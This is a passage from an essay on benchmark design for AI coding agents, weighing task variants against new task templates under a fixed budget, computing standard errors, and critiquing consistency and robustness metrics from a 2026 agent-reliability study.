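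New tasks of this kind are closer to real work than short generated functions, but they take a lot of labor to make. For SWE-Bench Pro, engineers built a working environment for each project, and people rewrote the descriptions, added requirements and checked the tests. Still, in a later audit, OpenAI judged about 30% of the tasks broken. *SWE-at-Scale* adds that the pace of software development limits the supply of real tasks, and proposes generating new tasks from past bug fixes.

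The number of tasks in a benchmark can also overstate how much independent evidence it provides when many tasks come from the same project. SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks come from only 11 projects, while DeepSWE, a benchmark described in *SWE-at-Scale*, has 113 tasks from 91 projects. Suppose a model solves half the tasks in each, and its success rate varies between projects with a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error for its performance on new projects is then 3.5 points for SWE-Bench Pro and 4.7 points for DeepSWE. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the standard errors are 6.3 and 4.8 points, so DeepSWE gives the more precise estimate despite having far fewer tasks.

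### What a fixed budget buys

The choice between variants and new tasks depends on their relative cost. Suppose it costs 10 units to write and check a new task template, and 1 unit to make, check and run each variant of it. With a budget of 1,100 units and the variances from the earlier Turbulence illustration, an evaluator could choose among these designs:

| Variants per template | Templates | Standard error, in points |
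|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 78 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 55 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 8.0 |

If a new template costs C times as much as a variant, the most precise design has about √(C × (σ² + ν)/τ²) variants per template. That is four in this example, and 12 or 13 if a template costs 100 times as much. So a few variants per template are worth having when new tasks are expensive.

This calculation accounts only for random error. If the templates leave out kinds of work that people ask for, an evaluator should spend the money on adding tasks of those kinds instead, even if the standard error is larger.

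Fixed items can predict performance well when the new tasks are similar. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) used small subsets of existing benchmarks to compare models. Subsets chosen from a whole benchmark predicted comparisons on unseen questions from the same source almost as well as they predicted comparisons on the full set they came from. The study didn't test code variants, but it shows that a fixed set can predict results on similar questions without being reworded.

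### Consistency as a separate measurement

Variants may also be worth using for what an average leaves out. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured consistency and robustness separately from accuracy. They tested 15 models on GAIA, a set of research and file-handling tasks, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. For consistency of outcomes, they ran each task five times and calculated

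C = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always solves 60 of 100 tasks and never solves the others has a C of 1. If it solves every task 60% of the time, C is 0.04 in the long run, although its average success rate is the same. With only five runs per task, chance raises the expected value from 0.04 to 0.23, so the measure makes erratic agents look more consistent than they are.

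C is also high for agents that nearly always fail. It is 0.81 for an agent with a 5% chance of solving each task and 0.16 for one with a 70% chance. This may partly explain why Rabanser and colleagues found smaller models to be at least as consistent as larger ones. A consistency score is therefore hard to interpret without the average success rate.

The study measured robustness to wording by dividing accuracy on paraphrased instructions by accuracy on the originals, capping the ratio at 1. Even if paraphrasing has no effect, chance will push some ratios below 1, and the cap prevents higher ratios from offsetting them. Models differed considerably on this measure, and the newest ones did modestly better. The study's measure of reliability combined consistency, robustness and how well agents predicted their own success. Across models released over two years, reliability improved moderately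 on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Neither benchmark consists of coding tasks, so the results may not carry over to coding agents.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend benchmarks that generate variations and repeat runs. They also argue that greater capability doesn't guarantee reliability unless the model never fails. Of two models that both succeed 80% of the time, one may always fail on the same kind of task, which users can learn to avoid, while the other may fail unpredictably.

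### When a single average is enough

For many decisions, this difference doesn't matter. Suppose a team gives an agent 1,000 varied tasks a month, checks every result and loses about the same time on each failure. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time will produce about 800 good results, whether its failures are random or always occur on the same kinds of task. If the benchmark has the same mix of tasks as the team's work, the team should choose the agent with the higher average, after allowing for price.

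Measuring the average also takes fewer runs than measuring consistency or robustness. Rabanser and colleagues accept that moderate reliability may be enough for coding assistants whose work a person reviews.

An average over all tasks is less useful to a company that runs one kind of task thousands of times without review. An agent that solves 90% of all tasks could still fail nearly all of the company's. The company needs the success rate for its kind of task and the chance of several successes in a row. Evaluators who have run several variants of each kind of task can already publish both numbers, with the number of runs and a standard error for each.
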